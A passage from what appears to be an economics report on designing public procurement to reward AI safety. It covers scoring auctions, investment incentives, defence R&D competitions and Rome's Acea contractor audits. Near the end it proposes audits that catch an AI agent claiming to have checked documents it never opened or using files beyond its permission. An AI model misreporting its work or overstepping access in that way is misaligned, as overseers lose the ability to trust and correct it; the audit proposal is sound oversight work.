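The next table applies the formulas of Andreyanov and colleagues to the single-contract example. Suppliers have the same up-front cost of safety, and their delivery costs are spread evenly over a range €6m or €8m wide. The net value is what the winner's safety is worth to the buyer, minus everything the buyer pays above the lowest possible delivery cost.

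| Suppliers allowed to bid | Winner's average safety points | Net value, €6m range | Net value, €8m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | €4.0m | €2.0m |
| 2 | 6.7 | €2.7m | €1.3m |
| 3 | 6.0 | €3.0m | €2.0m |
| 5 | 5.6 | €3.6m | €2.9m |

If five suppliers are interested, the buyer should pick one when delivery costs vary by €6m and admit all five when they vary by €8m. Admitting two is the worst choice in both cases, because the buyer pays for duplicated investment and gets little competition in return. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that the best number to admit is either one or all when costs are evenly spread and a mild condition on up-front costs holds. This is a reason not to shortlist two finalists as a compromise, at least when the buyer can't tell beforehand which suppliers are strongest.

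They also work out when a buyer with two suppliers should favour one without excluding the other. In one design, the buyer sets a minimum score and pays the favoured supplier a bonus for reaching it, whether or not it wins. The favoured supplier then takes part even if its costs are high, while a rival with high costs stays out. In the other design, the buyer sets a maximum score. The favoured supplier wins ties, so it can secure the contract by bidding exactly the maximum, but it must then pay the buyer a fee. The minimum suits cases where the cost of further improvement accelerates sharply, and the maximum suits those where it rises more gently.

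These designs may not be worth the trouble. In the paper's worked example of the first design, the buyer gains about 3% over either an ordinary scoring auction or a single supplier. An official who paid a bonus to a losing bidder, or collected a fee from a favoured one, would also find it hard to convince people that this was not corruption. Andreyanov and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and say that the buyer should name the favoured supplier publicly before anyone invests. They speculate that lawmakers could add such designs to procurement rules.

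Another objection for AI is that the theory gives no value to the safety of the losers' models, although those models go on serving other customers. In the example, the bidders' safety levels add up to 10 points on average however many take part, so admitting five suppliers spreads the same total over five models. A government that wants safer models across the whole market may prefer this spread to one very safe model. It may also want some competition to remain when the contract expires.

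A buyer that knows who is ahead might do the opposite and handicap the leader. Kovenock and Lu credit Che and Gale with showing that shortlisting and handicapping can be optimal when everyone knows everyone's costs. Deducting marks from a strong supplier keeps the contest close, which gives both sides a reason to invest. But if the buyer deducted marks from a supplier for having the safest model, developers would have less reason to get ahead on safety.

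### Investing before knowing one's costs

In the models discussed so far, suppliers know their own costs when they invest. But AI developers often start training before they know how well a safety method will work or how much the finished system will cost to run. In another group of models, firms invest first and learn their costs afterwards. Most of these models are about reducing costs, not raising quality, so they apply best to research that makes a safe system cheaper to provide.

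The results depend on whether rivals can see a supplier's investment. If they can't, and investment has diminishing returns, suppliers invest the same amount and the buyer pays the same whether the winner receives its own price or the second-lowest price. *Investments in First-Price and Second-Price Procurement Auctions* (Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci, 2026) attributes the proof to Tan (1992).

If rivals can see a supplier's investment, they may respond by cutting their prices. *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena and Cantillon, 2004) finds that firms therefore tend to invest too little when the buyer pays the winner the price it bid, as in most sealed tenders. Paying the winner the second-lowest price leads to more investment, because a firm's best bid is then its own cost, whatever its rivals have done. AI developers publish a lot of their safety research, so the case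 where rivals can see the investment may be the more relevant one.

Ceesay and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't always hold. In their model, two sellers can each have a low, medium or high cost, and an investment by one can make the other bid less aggressively. Paying the winner its own price can then encourage more investment, so the buyer sometimes prefers that rule. But if both sellers can invest and start out equal, paying the second-lowest price is better at getting both to invest. A buyer probably shouldn't choose between the two payment rules based on their effect on investment without knowing a lot about its suppliers.

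A buyer can also choose its rules before or after suppliers invest. Ceesay and colleagues cite Piccione and Tan (1996) among the papers that compare the two cases. Waiting has a fairly clear danger for an AI buyer, because once a developer has paid for safer training, the buyer can lower the reward and still benefit from that training. A developer that expects this will invest less in safer training.

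Information rents also depend on whether firms learn their costs before or after they invest. *Franchise Bidding, Regulation and Investment Costs* studies firms that compete for the right to serve a market as a monopoly. If they pay a sunk cost before learning their running costs, auctioning that right removes the need to distort prices to limit the winner's profit, but the distortion remains useful if they already know their running costs when they pay. By analogy, a buyer may have less reason to reward safety below its true value when developers invest before learning their costs.

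All these models require an investment that the buyer can observe or that lowers the supplier's own costs. When a buyer gets only a rough signal of a supplier's investment and can't prove anything in court, it has to rely on the prospect of future business. De Chiara finds that negotiation may then work better than an auction. Training a model to report honestly on its own work may be this kind of investment.

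### An auction run by a regulator

Bornstein and colleagues apply the idea of up-front costs directly to AI, although their auction is for regulation rather than purchasing. Developers pay to make their models safer and then submit them to a regulator. The regulator bans any model below a minimum standard and pairs the rest at random. Both models in a pair may go on the market, and the developer of the safer one also gets a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

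If there is only a minimum standard, every developer that takes part does exactly what it requires. The premium gives them a reason to do more. It also attracts some developers for which meeting the standard would not otherwise have been worth the cost.

The paper reports that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. Bornstein and colleagues calculated these figures from a model rather than by observing companies. They drew assumed values for market access and the premium from two standard probability distributions, then calculated what developers would do in equilibrium. Both percentages are roughly the largest gains, and the gains depend on how strict the minimum is. Under the simpler distribution, their formula implies that developers spend about 19% more than the minimum requires when meeting it costs a quarter of the highest possible value of taking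 part, but only about 8% more when meeting it costs nearly all of that value.

The one experiment with data tested the assumption that more compliance costs more. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender and increased the share of training photographs that showed the minority racial group from 5% to 50%. A measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Extra data costs money, so the result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but the experiment did not test how developers would respond to a premium.

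The comparison also favors the auction, because the regulator offers a premium only there. The assumed premium is large: for a developer with the average split between the two rewards, it is worth a third as much as access to the market. The paper gives a hypothetical $3bn as the value to Google of releasing a model, which would imply a premium of $1bn, but its example of a tax credit is only $10,000. Faster approval could be worth far more than the tax credit, but the regulator would have to offer something very valuable to get the reported gains.

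Each developer in the auction must beat only one randomly chosen rival, so its chance of earning the premium doesn't shrink as more developers enter. A government could try something similar by dividing a large purchase among several suppliers and giving the safer ones more of the work. This would keep more suppliers investing, but some of the work would go to less safe ones.

### Why a model provider may spend too little

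In many AI tenders, the bidder didn't train the model, so the company that did is rewarded for safety only through the fees it charges. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single provider that supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot that sometimes gives unqualified legal advice. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of such accidents.

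The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate their fees with the provider, add safety training that helps only their own product, and compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, but a unit of its data is less useful to a firm than a unit of the firm's own data, because the provider's data is more general.

The provider pays for its safety training before it negotiates fees with the firms. A safer model is worth more to the firms, but the provider gets only part of that extra value in fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the provider and the firms together. Suppose it gets half, the firms pay a fixed subscription, and the provider has to do four times as much training to double its contribution to each firm's safety. As long as the firms still do some safety work of their own, the provider does a quarter of the training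 that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and the firms. With twice as many client firms, it would do four times as much training. It does less when it charges by use, because usage fees raise the firms' running costs.

In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a certain level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, so too little work by the provider doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe. Ten firms may then each pay for work the provider could have done once. The final product becomes safer only if the provider goes beyond the level the firms would have reached anyway. In practice, many firms can't retrain a model well enough to fill the gap, which would make the provider's decision more important than it is in Tsoy's model.

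Firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and each firm ignores the losses it causes the others.

A provider can have a better chance than any single bidder of being part of the winning bid, because several bidders may use its model. In the earlier example, a safety point is worth €2m. If bidders with a combined 60% chance of winning all use the same provider, and the provider receives half the value of its safety work from whichever of them wins, one more point earns it 0.5 × 0.6 × €2m = €0.6m on average, and it invests to 3 points. If it received the full value, it would invest to 6. This assumes that bidders would pay more for a safer model. They might refuse if all of them used the same one, because extra safety would give none of them an advantage over the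 others.

In Tsoy's model, a government-imposed minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms never reduces investment, unlike in the model by Laufer and colleagues. But a very strict minimum could make the firms stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. A subsidy for the provider's safety work could correct the underinvestment directly, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

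The model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data but leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes the firms are alike and that AI lowers their costs only modestly. A provider that feared a catastrophe, or damage to its reputation from a serious accident, would have reasons to invest that the fees don't reflect.

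## What defence contractors invested in when design decided the award

If the theory of up-front costs is right, suppliers will pay for research before a tender when they have a good enough chance of winning a large enough contract. Weapons buying is a good test of this because the Pentagon has often awarded major contracts through design competitions. Contractors develop rival designs, partly at their own expense, and the winner then sells the finished product to the government.

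### Private research and design competitions

In *The Private R&D Investment Response to Federal Design and Technical Competitions* (1988), the economist Frank Lichtenberg studied how contractors respond. He used company accounts and federal contract records for 169 firms, and separated the contracts that the government awarded competitively from the rest.

Firms with more federal research contracts also spend more of their own money on research, but this could mean that research-minded firms win more contracts. To avoid this problem, Lichtenberg estimated how much the government might buy of the kinds of products each firm made. That amount depends mostly on what the government needs rather than how good any one firm's research is. When he used it to predict each firm's research contracts, the link with private research turned from positive to negative.

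Lichtenberg counted the firm's sales to the government separately, so this doesn't mean that government buying discourages research. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, conclude from his results that contracts raise private research mainly because the prospect of sales makes it more profitable, not because contracts make it cheaper to fund.

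*Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) found that each extra dollar of sales to the government, mostly for defence, came with 9.3 cents of company-funded research, compared with 1.7 cents for other sales. Competition over designs probably explains only part of the gap, because the 9.3-cent figure includes government sales without a design competition, and the government tends to buy products that need a lot of research anyway.

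The government also paid for some of the "company-funded" research. Contractors could choose their own research projects and add part of the cost to the overheads they charged on defence contracts, up to a ceiling they negotiated each year. In 1986 they spent $5.0 billion on such research and recovered about $2.2 billion, or 43%. Subtracting that share leaves a little over 5 cents of the contractors' own money per dollar of government sales, still about three times the figure for other sales.

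A contractor that spent more one year could negotiate a higher ceiling later, so an extra dollar of research could earn something back even though nearly all contractors were already over their ceiling. Using audit data on about 275 contractors, Lichtenberg estimated that the government eventually paid 37 cents of each extra dollar of research and 46 cents of each extra dollar spent on preparing bids. The general tax credit for research was worth only 7 or 8 cents per dollar at the time.

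Lichtenberg suggests that the government pays part of the cost as well as offering a prize because sharing the risk with the contractor may be cheaper than offering a bigger prize. The government could have openly promised to pay a fixed share of all research, but he thinks negotiating ceilings is useful partly because it shows officials what contractors are working on. That information could matter to a buyer of AI, since safety research is hard to judge from outside.

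A later study, *Innovation for hire* (2020), found a weaker pattern. Contractors with more federal business spent more on research, but they spent about the same amount per dollar of government work as per dollar of private work.

### How large the prize is

Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argues that defence procurement has to reward innovation by letting contractors make a profit on production. IDA (2013), a US defence research institute, explains that this profit arises when a contractor cuts its costs after agreeing a fixed price with the government. The government eventually discovers the savings and lowers the price, but it negotiates the next contracts before it knows the actual costs. If a contractor saves $1m on each aircraft and the government takes two years to notice, the contractor keeps $1m per aircraft for those two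 years.

Rogerson estimated the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects from stock-market data and found that they were large. Such estimates have to account for the chance of winning that is already included in a company's share price. If investors give a company an even chance and its market value rises by $200m when it wins, the contract's implied profit is $400m, because half of that was already in the share price. The estimate can be wrong if the guess about the odds is wrong or if investors misjudge future profits.

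*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) used stock-market reactions to value federal research contracts. On average, a contract was worth 19 times the revenue it could bring in directly. Most of this value went to large companies that could manufacture products as well as design them, which would make sense if investors were considering the production contracts that might follow.

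Cioaca also matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to listed companies and found that an extra $10m in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3m more of its own money on research. To separate cause from correlation, the study used changes in government demand that had little to do with any one company, such as windfalls in agencies' budgets and the end of the Cold War.

Cioaca's estimate and Lichtenberg's negative result for research contracts measure different things. Lichtenberg separated the contracts from the sales that came with them, while Cioaca's estimate includes the effect of expected sales. Cioaca thinks companies invest because a successful research contract carries an unwritten promise of production work without competition. The effect has weakened since reforms in the 1980s and 1990s loosened the connection between research and production contracts.

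NASA's search for a Moon lander shows how much a company may offer for such a chance. After paying three companies for earlier work, NASA chose only SpaceX in April 2021 to continue development. Blue Origin, one of the other two, protested unsuccessfully and offered to invest up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA didn't respond, but in May 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

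### Open and specified research competitions

In the design competitions, the government decided what it wanted and contractors competed to provide it. Since 2018 the US Air Force has also held research competitions in which small firms propose any technology they think the Air Force might need. It continued to run its usual competitions on narrowly specified topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft.

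Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024). Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential. Bidding below the maximum price earned no advantage, so these awards depended entirely on merit.

The number of winners depended on the budget, so firms just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, and any sudden difference in how they did afterwards was probably due to the award. Evaluators could hardly have arranged which firms fell on which side, because their scores often conflicted. For 81% of applicants, at least one of the three scores was inconsistent with the result. For example, a winner might have a lower team score than some losing firm.

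The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. The table shows how winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome by early 2023:

| Outcome | Open competition | Specified competition |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the research programme | +11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No clear effect |
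| Patent | +8.9 points | Possibly negative |
| Patent of above-average originality | +7 points | No clear effect |
| More awards from the research programme | No clear effect | Probably positive |

The outcome in the first row matters most to the Air Force, because the military can use a technology from the programme only by buying it under a separate contract. The increase is 69% of the average rate, though the margin of error is wide. Open awards were worth about $50,000 and specified ones about $150,000, so award size doesn't explain the difference.

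One weakness is that the first row counts any later defence contract, even one for a different technology. The rocket company Aevum won an open award for a $50,000 study in July 2019 and a $4.9m launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a study to improve a rocket, so the award may have helped mainly by introducing the company to a buyer.

Open competitions also attracted different firms, which were more often in places like Silicon Valley and more often had venture capital already. Howell and colleagues checked whether this explained the results:

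- Controlling for firms' age, size and technology made little difference.
- Among the specified competitions, winning led to more patents, and better ones, when the topic was less narrow.
- Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before entering an open one, winning the open one still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

The effect on venture capital was less robust, and in the third test it was no longer clear once the researchers added controls. Under the most cautious assumptions, unmeasured differences between firms could explain up to half of the gap between the two programmes in both defence contracts and venture capital.

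Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked because firms knew about useful technologies that the military had not considered. Many were already developing something for private customers, and the award gave them a reason to adapt it for defence. They could also show investors that a very large customer was interested.

### Letting suppliers propose safety measures

The casework agency has a similar problem. It can write tests for failures it knows about, but a company that has run AI agents for other customers has probably seen failures the agency hasn't thought of. If the tender gives marks only for a fixed list of measures, the company has no reason to offer anything else.

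The agency could reserve some of the safety points for measures that suppliers propose themselves. Under the example rule, which weights safety at 20%, capability at 30% and price at 50%, it might reserve 5 of the 20 safety points. Those 5 points would be worth up to €1.5m in price, enough to make suppliers think seriously about what to propose. The agency would still have to publish its criteria for marking the proposals, such as which failure each measure prevents and how the agency could test that it works.

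The drawback is that suppliers' marks are harder to predict than with a fixed test. A company deciding whether to spend €500,000 on a new safeguard would have to guess whether the evaluators will like it. That's a good reason to give most of the marks for things the agency can define in advance.

The Air Force results are also only indirect evidence for this idea. Its competitions were small and had many winners, while the casework tender has one. The results also cover what firms did after winning, not how much they invested beforehand. The agency could follow the Air Force's approach more closely by holding an open competition a year before the tender and paying ten firms €50,000 each to develop and demonstrate a safeguard. That would cost €500,000, about 3% of the contract. The agency could then score the best ideas in the main tender, though firms may hold back their best ideas if they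 expect rivals to copy them.

An easier option is for the agency to specify the failure it wants to prevent and let each supplier decide how to prevent it. It could, for example, ask for an agent that never claims to have checked a document it didn't open. The results for less narrow topics suggest that a buyer can gain something from openness while keeping some control over the subject.

### How defence differs from AI

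The biggest difference between defence contractors and AI developers is how much they depend on the government. The contractors in Lichtenberg's data made 69.5% of their sales to the Defense Department, and many weapons have hardly any other buyer. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers. They can do without a government customer, as Anthropic was prepared to do when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and they plan their research around a much larger market.

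Suppose an AI developer nevertheless responded to government sales as those contractors did. At 9.3 cents per dollar, a €15m contract would lead to about €1.4m of research. Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. At that share, about €84,000 of the research money would go to safety. A tender that gave marks for safety should lead to more safety spending than that, but it would still pay for very little training.

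Government demand can matter even when it makes up a small share of a supplier's sales. An early version of Cioaca's study, written with Sharon Belenzon, found that contracts stimulated corporate research more when market incentives were weak (Cioaca). Businesses already pay for AI systems that make fewer mistakes, so a government reward for reliability may add little. They may care less about whether an agent keeps records that a rejected applicant could use in an appeal, so marks for those records would probably change what suppliers invest in more than marks for reliability would.

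Reimbursement also made research cheaper for defence contractors. Lichtenberg estimated that each extra dollar of research eventually raised a contractor's ceiling by about 53 cents. The contractor recovered the Defense Department's share of that, which averaged 37 cents. The average contractor therefore paid 63 cents of each extra dollar itself, and needed a prize only 63% as large as an unsubsidised company would to justify the same research. An AI developer that made 5% of its sales to the government would get back less than 3 cents under the same rule, so applying the defence results directly to AI would overstate what a prize alone can achieve.

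AI contracts may offer a smaller prize as well. A contractor that wins a weapons competition can hope for years of production with few rivals. The winner of an AI contract can't count on that, especially in the US, where the new GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. An agency could promise to extend the contract if the system stays safe, but a long extension would make it harder to switch to a safer system later.

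Another problem is that none of these studies measured safety. They counted research spending, patents, publications and later contracts. If a tender rewards technical merit in general, suppliers will work on whatever earns marks most easily, which may well be capability. Safety research could even fall if it has to share staff and computing power with capability work.

Government money can change the kind of research companies do, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. Cioaca found that research contracts led companies to publish more science and hire more renowned scientists, with no effect on patents. David and colleagues describe an earlier study by Albert Link, in which federal funding reduced manufacturers' own basic research and increased their development work. A buyer that wants more safety research therefore has to give marks for safety itself, because a heavy weight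 on technical quality may not be enough.

The open competitions are probably the closest match to AI, because many of the firms had private customers too. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* suggests that openness suits technologies that are modular, easy for new firms to enter and widely used outside government. Tools for monitoring AI agents fit that description quite well, but frontier models don't, because few companies can afford to train one. The firms in the study also had only about 20 employees on average, so a $50,000 award and an introduction to the Air Force could make a difference to them. A small company that builds monitoring tools might respond in much the same way, but the same offer would have little effect on a leading AI developer.

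## Scoring safety from audited past performance

A reform in Rome comes close to a direct test of scoring safety, which the defence studies did not measure. Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around the city, told the contractors on its power grid that audits of their current jobs would count towards winning the next ones. A past-performance score is a mark of this kind, based on audits or ratings of a supplier's earlier contracts. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) used ten years of audit records to study how the contractors responded.

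### How Acea scored its contractors

Acea's contractors replace transformers, lay underground cables and maintain street lighting, and a mistake can electrocute someone. After some fatal accidents, Acea decided in 2007 to make the contractors work more safely. Its contracts already included penalties for poor work, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were inefficient.

Acea's engineers had been writing a memo about each site inspection. From October 2007 they carried tablets with a fixed list of 136 parameters and marked each one as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. On a typical visit they could judge about 34, of which roughly 85% concerned safety. Each week Acea chose the sites at random, and it randomly drew each team of three auditors from about 12 engineers. Francesco Decarolis, one of the researchers, warns in CORDIS's *Well earned reputations as a tool to fight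 corruption* that a contractor could bribe auditors for a better score. Random draws make that harder, because the contractor doesn't know who will come or when.

At first Acea told the contractors only that it was modernising its audits. Two months later it revealed that it would turn the results into a "reputation index":

reputation index = 100 × total weight of the checks passed / total weight of the checks made

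The index covered the previous 12 months, and each parameter had a weight from 2 to 10. Protective equipment, first-aid kits and a fence around the site each had a weight of 10, a fire extinguisher 9 and paintwork 2. Counting only protective equipment and paintwork, a contractor that passed the first check and failed the second would score 83 out of 100, while one with the opposite results would score 17.

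Acea planned to award contracts on this score:

score = 0.75 × discount below the price ceiling (in %) + 0.25 × reputation index

This is the linear price formula from the casework example. One index point was worth the same as a price discount of a third of 1%, or about €1,700 on a typical contract with a ceiling of around €510,000. Raising the index from 25 to 90 was worth about €110,000.

A contractor with fewer than seven audits in the past year got the average index of the bidders in that auction, so that the index would not shut out newcomers. Andreyanov and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that newcomers still had to pass checks on their capacity, finances and experience. They also say that they added the averaging rule themselves, so they helped to design the scheme they evaluated.

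| Date | What Acea did |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2007 | Began the new audits |
| 20 December 2007 | Announced that the audits would count in future auctions |
| By early 2009 | Held four more meetings with contractors |
| 18 May 2010 | Held the first scored auction |
| June 2011 | Went back to choosing the lowest price, but kept the audits |

At the meetings, Acea showed simulations of how a higher index would help a bidder. It told each contractor its index privately and published the distribution across all contractors.

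### How contractors responded

Contractors complied with about 25% of the audited parameters before the first announcement and more than 80% before the first scored auction. Compliance then settled at around 90%. The table shows the share of checks passed in the main categories:

| Category | Before the announcement | Before scored auctions | During scored auctions | Afterwards, to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
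| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Site regularity (fences, warning signs) | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Personnel | 32% | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

The figures in the first column are rough, because they come from two months of data, about 1,700 of the more than 300,000 marks in the dataset. But the increase is much too large to be noise, and it occurred both among contractors that won often and among those that won rarely.

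Contractors put more effort into the checks that carried more points. Before the announcement, they were about 20 percentage points less likely to pass a check with a weight of 10 than a similar one with a weight of 2. Afterwards, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to pass it. They also did better on items they could fix cheaply within a month, such as helmets and warning signs, than on items such as unsuitable machinery. This suggests they changed how they worked rather than bribing auditors, because a bribed auditor could have passed the machinery just as easily.

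### Blackouts and accidents

Contractors might have improved the audited parts of their work by neglecting the rest. To check this, Andreyanov and colleagues compared Acea's electricity service with that of other Italian distributors that had at least 200,000 customers. After 2007, the time Acea's customers spent in long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year relative to customers of the other distributors. This was a large improvement, since the average across all distributors was 94 minutes. Short blackouts also became less frequent. Planned power cuts increased, probably because Acea was doing more maintenance. Leakage in Acea's water business, which the reform did not cover, did not change relative to other utilities.

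These results make it unlikely that contractors were just neglecting whatever the auditors didn't check. But only Acea introduced the scheme, so the comparison can't fully separate the scheme's effect from that of anything else the company did to its grid in those years.

The evidence on accidents is much weaker. The researchers estimated how many fatal accidents the reform prevented instead of comparing accident counts. They used Heinrich's pyramid, a rule of thumb among Acea's engineers, in which one fatal accident corresponds to 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses in safety. If each failed safety check is one such lapse, and contractors behave the same way on every working day, the reform prevented about 163,000 lapses a year. That implies 0.54 to 0.82 fatal accidents avoided a year. The researchers then multiplied this by four workers per site and €1.62m per life to get a benefit of €3.5m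 to €5.3m a year.

This figure is almost certainly too high. It implies that the reform saved two or three lives a year, but the researchers' search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. Preventing four deaths every 15 years would be worth about €0.4m a year. The search may have missed some deaths, and fewer non-fatal injuries would add to the benefit.

Shorter blackouts bring an estimated benefit of €6.6m a year, with an hour without power valued at €2.50 for a household and €18.75 for a business. This estimate is based on a measured change in outcomes. For safety, the study shows that contractors followed the rules far more often, but not how many injuries this prevented.

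### What happened to prices

The next table shows how the winning discount changed compared with discounts at other Italian buyers of similar work, after adjusting for differences between the auctions. A larger discount means a lower price.

| Period | Change in winning discount |
|---|---|
| First announcement to early 2009 | 6 to 7 percentage points larger |
| Early 2009 to the first scored auction | No clear change |
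| Scored auctions | 3 to 5 points larger |
| After scoring ended | 6 to 8 points larger |

Prices probably fell at first because only contractors with ongoing work could be audited and build up an index. The number of firms bidding fell from 70 to 37 after the announcement, but the average auction still attracted about 11 bids, so each remaining firm bid roughly twice as often. Once most contractors had a high index, they had less reason to accept a low price to get another audit.

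The estimate for the second period is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Unadjusted discounts fell from an average of 21.7% before the announcement to 11.9% in 2010. The researchers attribute most of the gap between the unadjusted and adjusted figures to some auctions using a different award rule that encouraged small discounts. If the reform had caused the whole fall, it would have cost Acea €2.2m a year, still much less than the estimated value of the shorter blackouts.

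### Why better work did not cost more

One would normally expect a buyer to pay more for better work. If contractors differed only in their costs, the one with the lowest costs would win under either rule, and it would need a higher price to recover its spending on quality. In a simple two-bidder version of the researchers' model, Acea's weights would make the winner's discount a ninth smaller.

But scoring can make the competition closer when contractors also differ in how well they work. Suppose contractor P can do a job for 70% of the price ceiling and has an index of 76, while Q needs 74% and has an index of 88. Each knows the other's costs. If the lowest price wins, P can charge just under 74% and keep a profit of almost 4% of the ceiling. If Acea scores the index, Q's 12 extra points are worth 4% of the ceiling, which cancels out P's lower cost. The two are then evenly matched, so neither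 can make much profit. Acea pays either P about 70% or Q about 74%, which is no more than before, and it may get better work.

Andreyanov and colleagues looked for this effect in 479 bids from 34 scored auctions held in early 2011. They estimated each bidder's costs and simulated what would have happened if the lowest price had won:

| Average for the winner, as % of the price ceiling | Scored auction | Lowest price wins |
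|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Profit | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Discount | 26.8% | 27.0% |

Scoring led Acea to choose slightly more expensive contractors, but it also cut their profit by about 12%, or €1,100 per auction. The net difference in the discount is too small to distinguish from zero.

The simulation has limited explanatory value because it takes each contractor's index as given, and so compares the two rules after contractors had already paid to improve. Every index in those auctions was above 76, so the index could separate two bidders by at most 6 points of total score. Discounts ranged up to 44%, worth as much as 33 points. The index's effective weight was therefore much smaller than its published 25%, because nearly every contractor had improved by the time it counted.

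This is probably also one reason contractors disliked the scheme. A single contractor that raised its index from 25 to 90 could have charged about €110,000 more for a typical job and kept the same score. When its rivals improved too, it lost most of that advantage but still had to pay for better equipment and training.

### Why Acea stopped scoring

Acea held only about 35 scored auctions before it ended the scheme in June 2011. Contractors had opposed it strongly, and Acea's own staff disagreed about whether it was legal. EU rules encouraged buyers to score more than price, but the criteria had to concern the bid rather than the bidder, because scoring bidders could let buyers favour local firms. In the earlier version of the paper, Andreyanov and colleagues describe the legal question as open and intensely debated, and add that new managers had replaced the team that designed the reform.

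After that, Acea went back to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, but it kept the audits and newly allowed its inspectors to stop work over major violations until the contractor proved that it was fixing them. Compliance stayed at around 90% until the data end in 2017.

Acea later started rating its suppliers again, with a newer system that combines 12 indicators. It uses the result to grade suppliers and decide which of them need an improvement plan. In 2021 Acea also planned to use an outside sustainability rating in its tenders. Because it would accept proof that a supplier had filled in the questionnaire instead of a valid scorecard, the plan would reward paperwork more than performance.

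### What the audits, announcements and weights contributed

The audits alone seem to have done little to improve compliance. For two months contractors underwent the new inspections without knowing that anything depended on the results, and compliance stayed between 20% and 30%. Two months is a short trial, but the older inspections evidently hadn't produced good compliance either.

Most of the improvement followed the announcements. When the researchers searched the monthly figures for sudden changes, without specifying dates in advance, they found one at the first announcement and others during or just after the months of the second, third and fifth. A given contractor's compliance rose by about 20 percentage points at the first announcement. At the meetings, contractors learned both what Acea would reward and how they compared with their rivals, so the study can't separate the effect of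 the prospect of winning contracts from the effect of the comparison.

The weights on individual checks clearly affected what contractors worked on. The effect of the 25% weight on the whole index is harder to assess because Acea never tried another one. A weight of 10% might have worked nearly as well, because so many of the failures were cheap to fix.

Compliance kept rising during the scored auctions and stayed high after they ended, when a good index no longer gave contractors any advantage. By then, contractors had bought equipment and changed their routines, and inspectors could stop unsafe jobs. A contract term that the buyer enforces may therefore be enough to maintain standards that a scoring rule helped create. Acea's experience doesn't show whether the power to stop work would have produced the initial improvement without the scoring rule.

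### Ratings elsewhere in construction

Other buyers use past performance to decide how much work a contractor may bid for, or whether it may bid at all. In Massachusetts, state engineers rate each highway contractor at least twice, halfway through a project and at the end. The form in MassDOT's *Contractor Performance Reports* (2010) has nine categories, marked from 4 to 10, and safety counts for 20% of the total. The ratings help determine each contractor's bidding limits, and a rating below 80% is failing.

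A contractor with a very poor safety record can still pass in Massachusetts. The guidelines give a 4 for disregarding safety regulations, frequent injuries and workers who can't speak up about safety. A contractor with a 4 for safety and a 9 in every other category gets exactly 80%, which is enough to pass. Massachusetts could prevent this by also setting a minimum safety mark. The state's rating depends partly on how often workers are hurt, which gives contractors a reason to hide injuries, whereas Acea's auditors checked precautions directly. The directive contains no evidence on whether the ratings reduced accidents.

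Andreyanov and colleagues describe a simpler system at the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. A contractor gets a point each time it breaks its contract terms, and the point stays on its record for 12 months. If it gets three or more points in that time, the department may bar it from bidding for up to five years. This punishes repeated failures but doesn't reward better work.

The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder certifies a company's safety culture at one of five levels, and construction clients can ask for a certificate in their tenders. Certification can cover things that a site checklist misses, such as whether managers listen to warnings. But five levels are coarse, and if most bidders reach the same one, the certificate works like an entry condition. An audit that a company can prepare for also gives weaker evidence of what happens on an ordinary day than Acea's random visits do.

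### An audit index for AI suppliers

A government could build a similar index for AI by auditing systems that are already working for public agencies. Auditors would draw completed cases at random instead of work sites. For the casework system, the list might include these checks:

| Check on a sampled case | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every document it claims to have checked | 10 |
| The agent used only the files it had permission to use | 10 |
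| A person reviewed the draft before the system sent it | 8 |
| The supplier reported any known error on time | 8 |
| The log is complete enough to reconstruct the decision | 6 |
| The letter follows the agency's standard layout | 2 |

The first check covers something that is very hard to test before an award. Auditors with access to independent logs can compare what the agent reported with what it did, in cases that neither the agent nor the supplier knew would be audited. But auditors can't see everything this way, and the agency would have to write access to the logs into its contracts.

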